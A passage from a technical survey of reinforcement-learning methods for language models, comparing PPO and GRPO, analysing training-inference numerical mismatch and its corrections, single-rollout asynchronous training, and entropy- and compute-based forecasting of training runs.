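PPO beat GRPO at small batch sizes in both mathematics and the terminal tasks. In mathematics, at 1,024 or more rollouts per update, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO and tied with the PPO versions that bootstrapped less. In the terminal tasks, PPO still led by 4.6 to 5.9 points at 512 rollouts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048.

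The simulated control tasks showed the same pattern. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO matched or beat PPO in 15 of 18 comparisons. PPO led in the other three, which involved the running robot with longer episodes and light bootstrapping. GRPO also needed more rollouts per update to overtake PPO when episodes were longer. In a pole-balancing task, it overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 rollouts per update for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions.

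### The cost of reaching the same score

At small budgets, the value model greatly reduced the computation needed for terminal tasks. PPO with 128 rollouts per update and an α of 0.5 scored about the same as GRPO with 512 rollouts, but used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. Including the 50 GPU-hours of pretraining raises PPO's total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's.

That match holds only for the two test benchmarks. On 500 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, the PPO run scored 56.1% and the GRPO run 61.5%. The value model still helped at equal batch sizes, but it did not make up for the PPO run having only a quarter as many rollouts.

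At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less computation. Wei and colleagues conclude that value models are worth using only at small budgets, but their test scores make that less certain. PPO with 512 rollouts and an α of 1.5 scored 38.8%, almost the same as GRPO's 38.9% with four times as many. On the held-out tasks, though, GRPO's larger run scored 70.8%, compared with 62.3% for the PPO run.

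### Why the lead changes

Wei and colleagues explain these results by how closely each method's gradient matches the direction of the true gradient. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine similarity between the two is roughly $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where $c$ is the method's alignment and $\nu$ is its noise scale.

Bootstrapping usually lowers both numbers, which helps in small batches but hurts in large ones. Setting the two methods' expected similarities equal and squaring both sides gives

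$$\frac{c_P^2}{1+\nu_P/B}=\frac{c_G^2}{1+\nu_G/B},$$

where $P$ stands for PPO and $G$ for GRPO. Solving for $B$ gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^*=\frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G-c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2-c_P^2}.$$

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.6 and a noise scale of 200, while GRPO has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 2,000. Then

$$B^*=\frac{0.36\times2{,}000-0.81\times200}{0.81-0.36}=\frac{558}{0.45}=1{,}240.$$

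| Rollouts per update | PPO's similarity to the true gradient | GRPO's similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1,240 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 8,192 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The result is sensitive to how much PPO bootstraps. If lighter bootstrapping raised PPO's alignment to 0.85 and its noise scale to 600, the crossover would move to about 11,000 rollouts. If the two methods had equal alignment and PPO had less noise, GRPO would never overtake PPO, although they would become almost indistinguishable in large batches. This fits the results in which GRPO and lightly bootstrapped PPO performed equally well.

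Doubling both noise scales doubles the crossover batch size, which may explain why GRPO needs larger batches to catch up on longer tasks. GRPO's noise scale in the robot task rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions. The formula for expected similarity was accurate on the control tasks, with a median error of 0.003 for the robot and 0.015 for the pole.

A team cannot yet use the crossover formula to choose a batch size for a language model. Wei and colleagues measured alignment and noise scale only in the control tasks. The formula also describes a single update to a fixed policy, whereas the two methods produce different policies over a whole run. In addition, the optimiser used for language models changes the direction of the gradient before applying it.

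The training results also have limits. Each language task used one starting model, and the terminal results come from one training run per setting, so their error bars show only the variation between repeated evaluations. Every run had a fixed number of updates, and the study did not vary the size of the policy or value model. The PPO recipe also normalised advantages, which Qi and colleagues advise against, so a better recipe might keep PPO ahead for longer.

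### Choosing for a particular run

The results support a rough rule based on the number of rollouts per update and the length of the task.

| Task | Use a value model with light bootstrapping | Use a group average |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses of up to about 4,000 tokens | Up to about 256 rollouts | From about 1,000 rollouts |
| Agent tasks with many turns | Up to at least 512 rollouts | From about 2,000 rollouts, if they are cheap |

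Between these ranges, both are worth testing. The table does not cover single responses of tens of thousands of tokens, but the VAPO and BPCO results suggest that a well-tuned value model can help there.

Higher rollout costs can make PPO a better choice than GRPO. If the value model makes PPO cost 25% more per rollout, PPO breaks even when it reaches the same score with 20% fewer rollouts. If sandboxes, paid tools or language-model judges then double GRPO's cost per rollout, the value model's cost stays the same, so PPO needs only 11% fewer rollouts to break even. A team with expensive rollouts should therefore consider a smaller batch and a value model, even if it could afford a batch large enough for GRPO to match PPO.

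A full-sized value model may not fit in memory, regardless of how much compute the rollouts take. In that case, a smaller one is worth trying before giving up on value models, particularly if the run can sample only one response per prompt.

Public information about which laboratories use a value model is incomplete. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained R1 with GRPO, which has no value model, and published its reasons. Li and colleagues also list Kimi k1.5, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1 as trained without a value model, and ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking as trained with one. Hou and colleagues also used a value model in training GLM-5.2. OpenAI did not name an algorithm when it announced o1.

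## Keeping the training data close to on-policy

Value models and group averages both estimate advantages for the policy that generated the rollouts, which is never exactly the policy being trained. The two differ when a run makes several updates on one batch, when the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software, or when an asynchronous system trains on rollouts from older versions of the model.

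Making several updates from each batch of rollouts is the easiest source of off-policy data to avoid. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested its effect on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 102,400 rollouts and 800 updates in each run. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 28.5% when each update used a fresh batch of 128 rollouts, and 26.8% when rollouts were collected 512 at a time and split into quarters for four updates.

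Numerical mismatch arises even if the generation and training programs load identical weights, because they add numbers in different orders and round the results. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that at one point in a solution by Qwen3-8B, the generation software ranked "that" as the most probable next token, while the training software gave a 56% probability to a colon and a new paragraph.

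### How small differences multiply

Most tokens differ far less than this, but the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The table shows how much the two programs' probabilities for a whole response can differ.

| Tokens | Ratio if every token differs by 0.1% in the same direction | Typical ratio if the differences are random, with a standard deviation of 1% |
|---|---|---|
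| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 2.7 |

Random differences partly cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio grows with the square root of the length instead of the length itself.

Importance sampling could correct the mismatch exactly by weighting each response by its probability ratio, but a few responses would then dominate the batch. With random per-token differences of 1%, the effective batch size falls to 37% of the actual size for responses of 10,000 tokens, and to less than 1% for responses of 50,000.

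Weighting each token by its own ratio is much less noisy. It corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text before it, which still came from the other version of the policy. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient error from an uncorrected mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the response length. This is an upper bound, so real errors may grow more slowly.

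### What happens without mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests whether mismatch alone can ruin a training run. It introduces VeXact, generation software whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the training software and does every addition in the same order, whatever the batch size. This makes it somewhat slower.

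The cleanest test compared two training runs that differed only in their generation software. Both trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with one update per batch. With ordinary generation software, the training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept rising to 0.75. Reward on the 2024 AIME ended at 0.07 with the ordinary software and 0.53 with VeXact.

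A run can take the old probability in PPO's ratio from the generation software's records or have the training software recompute it, but recomputing it leaves the mismatch out of the ratio. Both options failed in GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B. The training reward fell almost to zero with recomputed probabilities and to about 0.4 with recorded ones, but stayed near 0.93 with VeXact.

Using the recorded probabilities corrects the ratio, but the gradient still comes from the training software's version of the policy. In the first ten steps of a small test, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage. The paper reports no such tokens with VeXact. This is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update on one can move another the wrong way.

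### Higher precision

Matching every operation between generation and training takes specialised engineering. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the simpler change of using the older FP16 format for both.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the exponent | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for the fraction | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
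| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 65,500 |

FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16, and using it reduced the mismatch over whole responses by a factor of about 24. Its narrow range can round small gradients to zero. Standard software prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. Very large models may also produce numbers above FP16's limit.

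The team tested this with the small model and the 1,460 solvable problems later used to test DPPO. With BF16, GRPO collapsed after reaching 73% training accuracy in one framework and 84% in another. With FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance sampling reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Training in BF16 while generating in 32-bit precision was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long.

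FP16 helps less in other set-ups. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, with three runs per method. Switching to FP16 raised average accuracy by less than 0.3 points on each model. GSM8K solutions are short, so less mismatch could build up in these runs. Rounding is also only part of the problem in a mixture of experts.

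### Replaying the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, two subnetworks, or experts, may have nearly equal scores for a token. A tiny rounding difference can then make the training software pick a different expert, which changes everything computed after it. Yu and colleagues found that these disagreements were a major cause of the largest mismatches.

Routing replay records which experts the generation software used and makes the training software use the same ones. It requires storing and transferring those choices for every token, and it does not remove ordinary rounding differences.

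In one run, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with replay, and its average score stayed between 63.7% and 66.8% from update 1,000 to update 1,450. Two similar runs without replay were also still working at update 1,000, when all three runs scored between 64.0% and 66.5%, so the comparison doesn't show that replay was necessary.

Z.ai faced a similar problem with its open model GLM-5, whose attention mechanism selects 2,048 earlier positions for each token. Storing these selections would take too much space, so Z.ai used a selection routine that always returns the same result for the same input. With faster routines that lacked this property, performance dropped sharply within a few steps.

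### Correcting or dropping tokens

A run can also leave the mismatch in place and adjust each token's gradient using its *mismatch ratio*, which is the training software's probability for the token divided by the generation software's, both computed with the old model weights. *Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) multiplies the gradient by this ratio up to a cap. *IcePop* also multiplies by the ratio, but drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range, on the assumption that they do more harm than good. TIS keeps these tokens on the assumption that they still carry useful information.

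GLM-5 used IcePop, with a range of 0.5 to 2, for reasoning tasks. For agent tasks it used *double-sided clipping*, which replaces the mismatch ratio and PPO's ratio with a single ratio, the updated policy's probability divided by the recorded probability. Tokens whose ratio falls outside the allowed range contribute nothing to the update, whereas ordinary PPO clipping keeps such a token if the update would move its ratio back towards the range.

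Suppose the generation software gave two tokens a probability of 0.10, and the training software gives one 0.25 and the other 0.03. Before any update, the rules assign these weights:

| Rule | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| IcePop, range 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Double-sided clipping, range 0.7 to 6 | 2.5 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap treats likely and unlikely tokens inconsistently. The same numerical disturbance changes the ratio a lot for an unlikely token but very little for a likely one. If $p$ is the training software's probability and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token, the mismatch ratio is

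$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The distribution of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on how likely the token was. Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) therefore limits $\varepsilon$ itself, which caps the ratio at $1+2.3(1-p)$. The cap is 3.1 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.2 for one with probability 0.9.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
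|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS came first on all three models, but its lead over IcePop was less than one point, close to the variation between runs.

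Results on longer solutions conflict. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 tests, GRPO with TIS collapsed, while dropping whole responses with a high mismatch ratio kept training stable but slow. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, TIS was the only correction that prevented a collapse. Combining the two methods may be safer. In the VeXact experiments, using TIS and also dropping the worst responses came closest to the run without mismatch. The thresholds still need tuning, and most teams have no run without mismatch to tune them against.

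Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* that using separate ratios for mismatch and policy updates can also discard harmless tokens. Suppose a token's mismatch ratio is 2.5 and later updates multiply its probability by 0.4. The updated policy then gives the token the same probability as the generation software did when sampling it, but IcePop still drops the token.

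This method uses a single ratio and adds small random disturbances to the inputs of every layer during training to make the policy less sensitive to numerical noise. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it averaged 37.9%, compared with 36.4% for the best masking method and 35.8% for GRPO.

### Numerical fault or optimisation failure?

Qi and colleagues trace the instability to floating-point precision. Zhang and colleagues call the instability an optimisation problem, because the size of the mismatch depends on how training changes the weights.

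In a run training Qwen3-4B-Base with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the mismatch and gradient size both grew, and accuracy collapsed at about step 300. Reducing the rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low with the same software and precision. The suspected cause is that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where small rounding differences have large effects.

A tenfold lower learning rate may only delay the collapse. Zhang and colleagues reply that the slower run did not follow the same course at a tenth of the speed, because its progress surged at about step 1,500. The surge makes a pure delay less likely but doesn't rule out a later collapse.

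Keeping the learning rate low throughout wastes time early in the run, so they reduce it only later. Average response length in their runs jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They halve the learning rate at a fixed interval, equal to 1.8 times the step at which this jump occurs, until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised training and raised peak accuracy for both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The rule depends on a clear jump, which may not occur if the starting model already writes long solutions.

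The two explanations are compatible. VeXact prevented collapse without a lower learning rate, so numerical differences were necessary for the failure in those runs. But rounding error alone doesn't explain why the mismatch grows during training. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before each collapse, until one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them one near 0. A likely cause is a cycle in which rounding differences distort the updates, and the distorted updates move the weights to values where rounding matters more. Either higher precision or smaller updates could interrupt this cycle.

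A team can therefore start with the easiest changes. FP16 is worth trying first if the model's values fit its range, and a mixture-of-experts model may also need routing replay. If the mismatch between training and inference still grows, a lower learning rate or a ratio correction can limit it.

### Why groups are awkward in asynchronous training

Agent tasks vary greatly in length, so in a synchronous run most of the hardware can sit idle while the longest rollouts finish. An asynchronous system keeps generating new rollouts while it trains on finished ones. The *policy lag* is the number of policy updates between generating a rollout and training on it.

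Some systems also load new weights in the middle of a rollout, so one response may contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Recomputing the old probabilities would then require keeping all those versions. Double-sided clipping avoids this by using the probabilities recorded during generation.

GLM-5's asynchronous system also discarded a rollout if its oldest tokens came from a policy version that was too old. It passed the sampled tokens to the training software instead of the text, because converting text back into tokens can split it differently, and the software would then train the policy on tokens it never sampled.

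GLM-5 still sampled groups of rollouts for each agent task. A group average isn't available until the last rollout in the group finishes, and the others become more out of date while they wait. Suppose 90% of rollouts take ten minutes and 10% take an hour. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one slow rollout is

$$1-0.9^8 = 0.57,$$

so more than half of the groups take an hour. Failed rollouts cause another problem. When a test environment crashed, GLM-5's system either filled the gap by repeating valid rollouts or, if no more than half the group was valid, dropped the whole group.

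### One rollout per prompt with a value model

In July 2026, Hou and colleagues introduced single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), which samples one rollout per prompt and can train on it as soon as it finishes. A pretrained value model supplies the baseline, and double-sided clipping handles mismatch and lag. SAO updates the value model twice for each policy update to help it keep up with the policy, and freezes its attention layers because they had produced unstable gradients.

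The comparison of SAO with GRPO used Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 rollouts per update for both methods. In the mathematics tasks, the policy could run Python code. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | n/a |
| GRPO with double-sided clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |

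Ordinary GRPO collapsed at about step 160, and the table gives its last score before that. Most of the gain over ordinary GRPO in mathematics came from the clipping, which GRPO can also use. Single rollouts with a value model added about 4 points on each mathematics benchmark and 3 on SWE-bench Verified. SAO needed the value model. Replacing it with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards lowered the AIME score to 79.8%.

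SAO also suits tasks that give feedback on only one response. In a simulated writing task, Hou and colleagues changed the rewarded style during the run. The policy adapted faster with a value model than with an average of the last 128 rewards, which still included rewards for the old style.

### SAO without value pretraining

The pretrained value model is not public, so *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a lightweight version, LiSAO. Its value model started as a copy of the policy and trained for only ten steps before policy training began. The paper compared LiSAO with GRPO on Qwen3-4B for 500 steps, in ordinary mathematical reasoning and in an agent task where the policy solved mathematics problems with a Python interpreter.

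In reasoning, GRPO's average score over three years of AIME problems was 11.1 points higher than LiSAO's at step 200, but only 1.7 points higher at the end. In the agent task, LiSAO was 6.0 points behind GRPO at step 100 and finished 1.4 points ahead.

The untrained value model probably explains the slow start. When policy updates began, its explained variance was about −3 in reasoning and −5 in the agent task, far worse than a constant guess. Bai and colleagues attribute the later lead in the agent task to the value model, which can give different turns different advantages. But LiSAO used double-sided clipping and their GRPO runs did not, so the clipping may explain some or all of the 1.4-point lead.

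The proposed method, Li²SAO, begins with groups of eight rollouts. The policy learns from group averages while the value model learns to distinguish successful responses from failed ones. Training switches to single rollouts once the value model passes an accuracy test, or after 150 steps at the latest.

| Accuracy at step 500 | Reasoning | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 61.9% | 63.2% |
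| Li²SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% |

Li²SAO was also ahead of both methods at steps 100 and 200. It lets teams start single-rollout training without a separate pretraining stage, but they have to accept the delays of group sampling for roughly the first 140 steps.

### Single rollouts without a value model

*FlashREINFORCE* drops the value model as well. It samples one rollout per prompt, subtracts the batch's average reward and makes one update. It weights each token's gradient by the token's probability ratio, without clipping. It instead measures how far the policy has moved on each sampled token, using the same two-outcome KL divergence as DPPO, and discards the whole response if the average exceeds a threshold.

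Earlier work found batch averages unstable, and Hu and colleagues trace this partly to how the loss combines responses of different lengths. Suppose half the responses are correct and have 1,000 tokens, while the other half are wrong and have 3,000. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. If the loss averages over all tokens, correct responses supply a quarter of them and wrong ones three quarters, so the average advantage is

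$$0.25\times0.5 - 0.75\times0.5 = -0.25.$$

Averaging within each response first brings this back to zero. In one run, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates after a switch to averaging over all tokens. With averaging by response, it was 17.2%. DAPO and VAPO did better with averaging by token, but both also sampled groups of responses to the same prompt, which tend to have more similar lengths.

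FlashREINFORCE trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates at a policy lag of about four. Average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. To test the baseline, the paper compared 128 prompts with one rollout each against 32 prompts with four rollouts each, using the same loss. Over about 4,000 updates, the average scores differed by less than half a point.

The training problems in this comparison favoured the batch average. The starting model solved each of them between 20% and 80% of the time, so a single baseline fitted them fairly well. A wider range of difficulty would be a harder test of the batch average.

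On Qwen3-30B-A3B with a Python tool, FlashREINFORCE scored 67.1% at a lag of about eight, while GRPO scored 60.3% at a lag of about one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of single rollouts, because the GRPO runs also did not use FlashREINFORCE's loss or its rule for dropping responses.

Hu and colleagues also argue for dropping whole responses rather than single tokens, which are what SAO drops, because a dropped token still influenced the text after it. In their test, training collapsed by step 1,237 when they dropped tokens but remained stable through step 2,160 when they dropped responses. However, both versions used a threshold of 0.001, which is much stricter for a single token than for an average over a response. It would drop a token whose probability fell from 0.50 to 0.47, while SAO's range of 0.7 to 6 would keep it.

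## Watching a run and predicting its course

Several measurements, including drift between the generation and training software, can reveal a failing run before its accuracy drops. Few are informative alone, and the training reward is particularly easy to misread. If a run logs the reward after discarding groups with identical rewards, the average can stay near 0.5 while the policy improves.

Accuracy on held-out problems is a better measure of progress. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which introduced the ScaleRL recipe, held out 1,000 problems from its training set and sampled 16 responses to each every 100 steps.

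Response length is more useful when tracked alongside the share of responses that hit the length limit. In the ScaleRL experiments with 768 responses per update, training typically became unstable once that share reached 10–15%, and runs did not recover without intervention. With the final recipe, the share for an 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 5% for over 90% of training.

The size of the gradient depends on the batch size, so it is comparable only between runs with the same batch size. It should shrink as the policy fits its problems, and Zhang and colleagues take a growing gradient as a sign that noise is replacing signal. The normal share of clipped tokens varies by method, so a sudden change in the share matters more than its level.

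| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises but held-out accuracy doesn't | Overfitting, or a verifier fault | Regrade rewarded responses by hand. Correct answers point to overfitting. |
| Responses shrink from the first steps | Biased value model, or a length penalty | Set the policy's λ to 1. If the shrinking stops, the value model caused it. |
| More responses hit the length limit | Harder reasoning, or rambling | Compare the lengths of correct and wrong responses, and count those with no answer. |
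| Entropy nears zero and accuracy stalls | Mastered problems, or lost variety | See whether the uninformative groups are all correct or all wrong. |
| Entropy and length both shoot up | Entropy bonus too strong, or upper clip limit too loose | Resume from a checkpoint with one of them changed. |
| Clipped share jumps | Updates too large, or software mismatch | Compute the ratios before the first update. Any departure from 1 is mismatch. |
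| Gradient and drift grow together | Noisy updates, or a software fault | Resume with a lower learning rate. A fault should remain. |
| Explained variance is negative | Value model lags the policy, or never learned | Freeze the policy and train only the value model. |

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Accuracy alone would not explain the failure, but responses had also grown to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. The policy had stopped finishing its answers, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether it could still do the mathematics. Because nearly every response failed, the policy had no differences in reward to learn from in most updates.

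### How entropy collapses

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

If the policy answers 17 × 4 with 68 a quarter of the time, and we again treat all wrong numbers as one token, the entropy is 0.56. Training first raises the entropy to 0.69, when right and wrong answers are equally likely. Every further improvement lowers it, to 0.33 when 68 has a probability of 0.9 and to 0.06 at 0.99.

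Reinforcing a rare token therefore raises entropy, while reinforcing a likely one lowers it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance. For an idealised policy with a separate parameter for every token in every state, one update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the entropy by about

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\,A(s,a)\big).$$

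This version applies to the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly it changes the policy's probabilities. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies the advantage by the token's probability. In the example, the covariance is −0.21 when 68 has a probability of 0.25 and +0.21 when its probability is 0.75.

A pre-trained model already tends to favour the steps that lead to correct answers, so the covariance is mostly positive. It stayed positive throughout a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B and was larger on easy problems. It was also far larger for a few tokens than for the rest. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

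Low entropy then slows learning. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) points out that the rollouts in a group become more alike, so their relative advantages carry less information. The gradient also shrinks, and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) gives an entropy-dependent limit on its size. In the two-token example, sampling 68 at a probability of 0.99 gives a log-probability gradient of only 0.01. The policy also rarely samples the alternatives, so it seldom discovers a better one.

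### Does entropy predict the reward?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Validation accuracy $R$ closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The formula predicts a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. Suppose accuracy is 20% at an entropy of 0.6 and 40% at 0.2. Then $a$ is 0.33 and $b$ is 0.81, and using up the remaining entropy would bring accuracy to only about 47%.

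The curve was fitted to the first 36 steps of runs on Qwen2.5 models and used to predict the next 200. The typical error in final accuracy was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. Changing the method of estimating advantages did not change the curve.

But accuracy and entropy both change during training, so a close fit doesn't show that one limits the other. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by holding entropy near its starting level while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose, and ended higher than in an ordinary run. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

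Other results also show that the relation has limits. Two ScaleRL runs with different batch sizes had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the one with larger batches did much better on downstream tests. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method that drove entropy close to zero early on still scored 71.0% on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which deliberately minimising entropy improved performance. Cui and colleagues don't consider their formula universal. It is reasonable to use it to forecast an ordinary run whose entropy is falling, but it gives little reason to aim for a particular level of entropy.

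### Remedies for collapse

The usual remedy for falling entropy is an entropy bonus, but its coefficient is hard to set. In tests by Cui and colleagues, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve accuracy. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy. Jin and colleagues had more success with a bonus that applies only when entropy falls below its starting level.

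Whether to use an entropy bonus and a KL penalty may depend on how hard the problems are for the starting model. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) got the best results with both terms on problems the starting model solved 30–60% of the time. On problems it solved at most 6% of the time, the same terms destabilised training.

The clipping limits also affect entropy, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that they do so even when rewards are random. The upper limit lowers entropy by restricting increases in probability, and the lower limit raises entropy by restricting decreases. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues found that DAPO's higher upper limit made entropy rise during training, while a wider lower range caused the worst entropy collapse. More updates per batch sped up the change in either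 direction.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a random selection of them, equal to 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
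| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Neither method guarantees stability. The run in which the model stopped finishing its answers used Clip-Cov. *What Broke & Why* also reports a run in which Clip-Cov helped early but response length later collapsed.

### Forecasting from the early part of a run

The ScaleRL study predicts accuracy from compute instead of entropy. It fits the curve

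$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

to the pass rate on held-out problems. $C$ is the compute used so far and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress follows a different pattern.

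The largest test trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

This forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests, because the fitted curve put the run at 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The test therefore shows that the run stayed stable and kept levelling off as predicted, but not that a team can predict the ceiling while accuracy is still rising quickly.

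Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this curve with one that rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then checked them against the runs up to step 350, by which point compute had nearly doubled. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the constant rise, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning.

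A team can start by fitting both curves to held-out accuracy and checking them against the next few evaluations. The ceiling is hard to estimate until the data bend away from the constant rise.

### Higher ceilings and faster progress

The fitted values show which changes raise the ceiling and which only help a run reach it sooner. All rows except Scout are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| ScaleRL setting | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$, GPU-hours | $B$ |
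|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture of experts | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |
| 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, same batch size | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |

Larger batches and longer responses slow early progress but raise the highest pass rate that training can reach. If the runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 both started from a pass rate of 0.35, the smaller batch would lead until about 35,000 GPU-hours. A comparison that ended before then would favor the smaller batch, even though the larger one would be better for a long run.

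In earlier tests on a weaker recipe, replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling substantially. Using 32-bit precision in the output layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of advantage normalisation, a length penalty, and updating the generators continuously instead of in alternating phases mainly affected speed.

These categories depend on the rest of the recipe. Undoing one choice at a time from the complete ScaleRL recipe left all the ceilings within 0.02 of one another, even with DAPO's loss or without the extra precision. In that setting, CISPO's main advantage over DAPO's loss was speed, with a $B$ of 2.01 compared with 1.77.

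### Batch size

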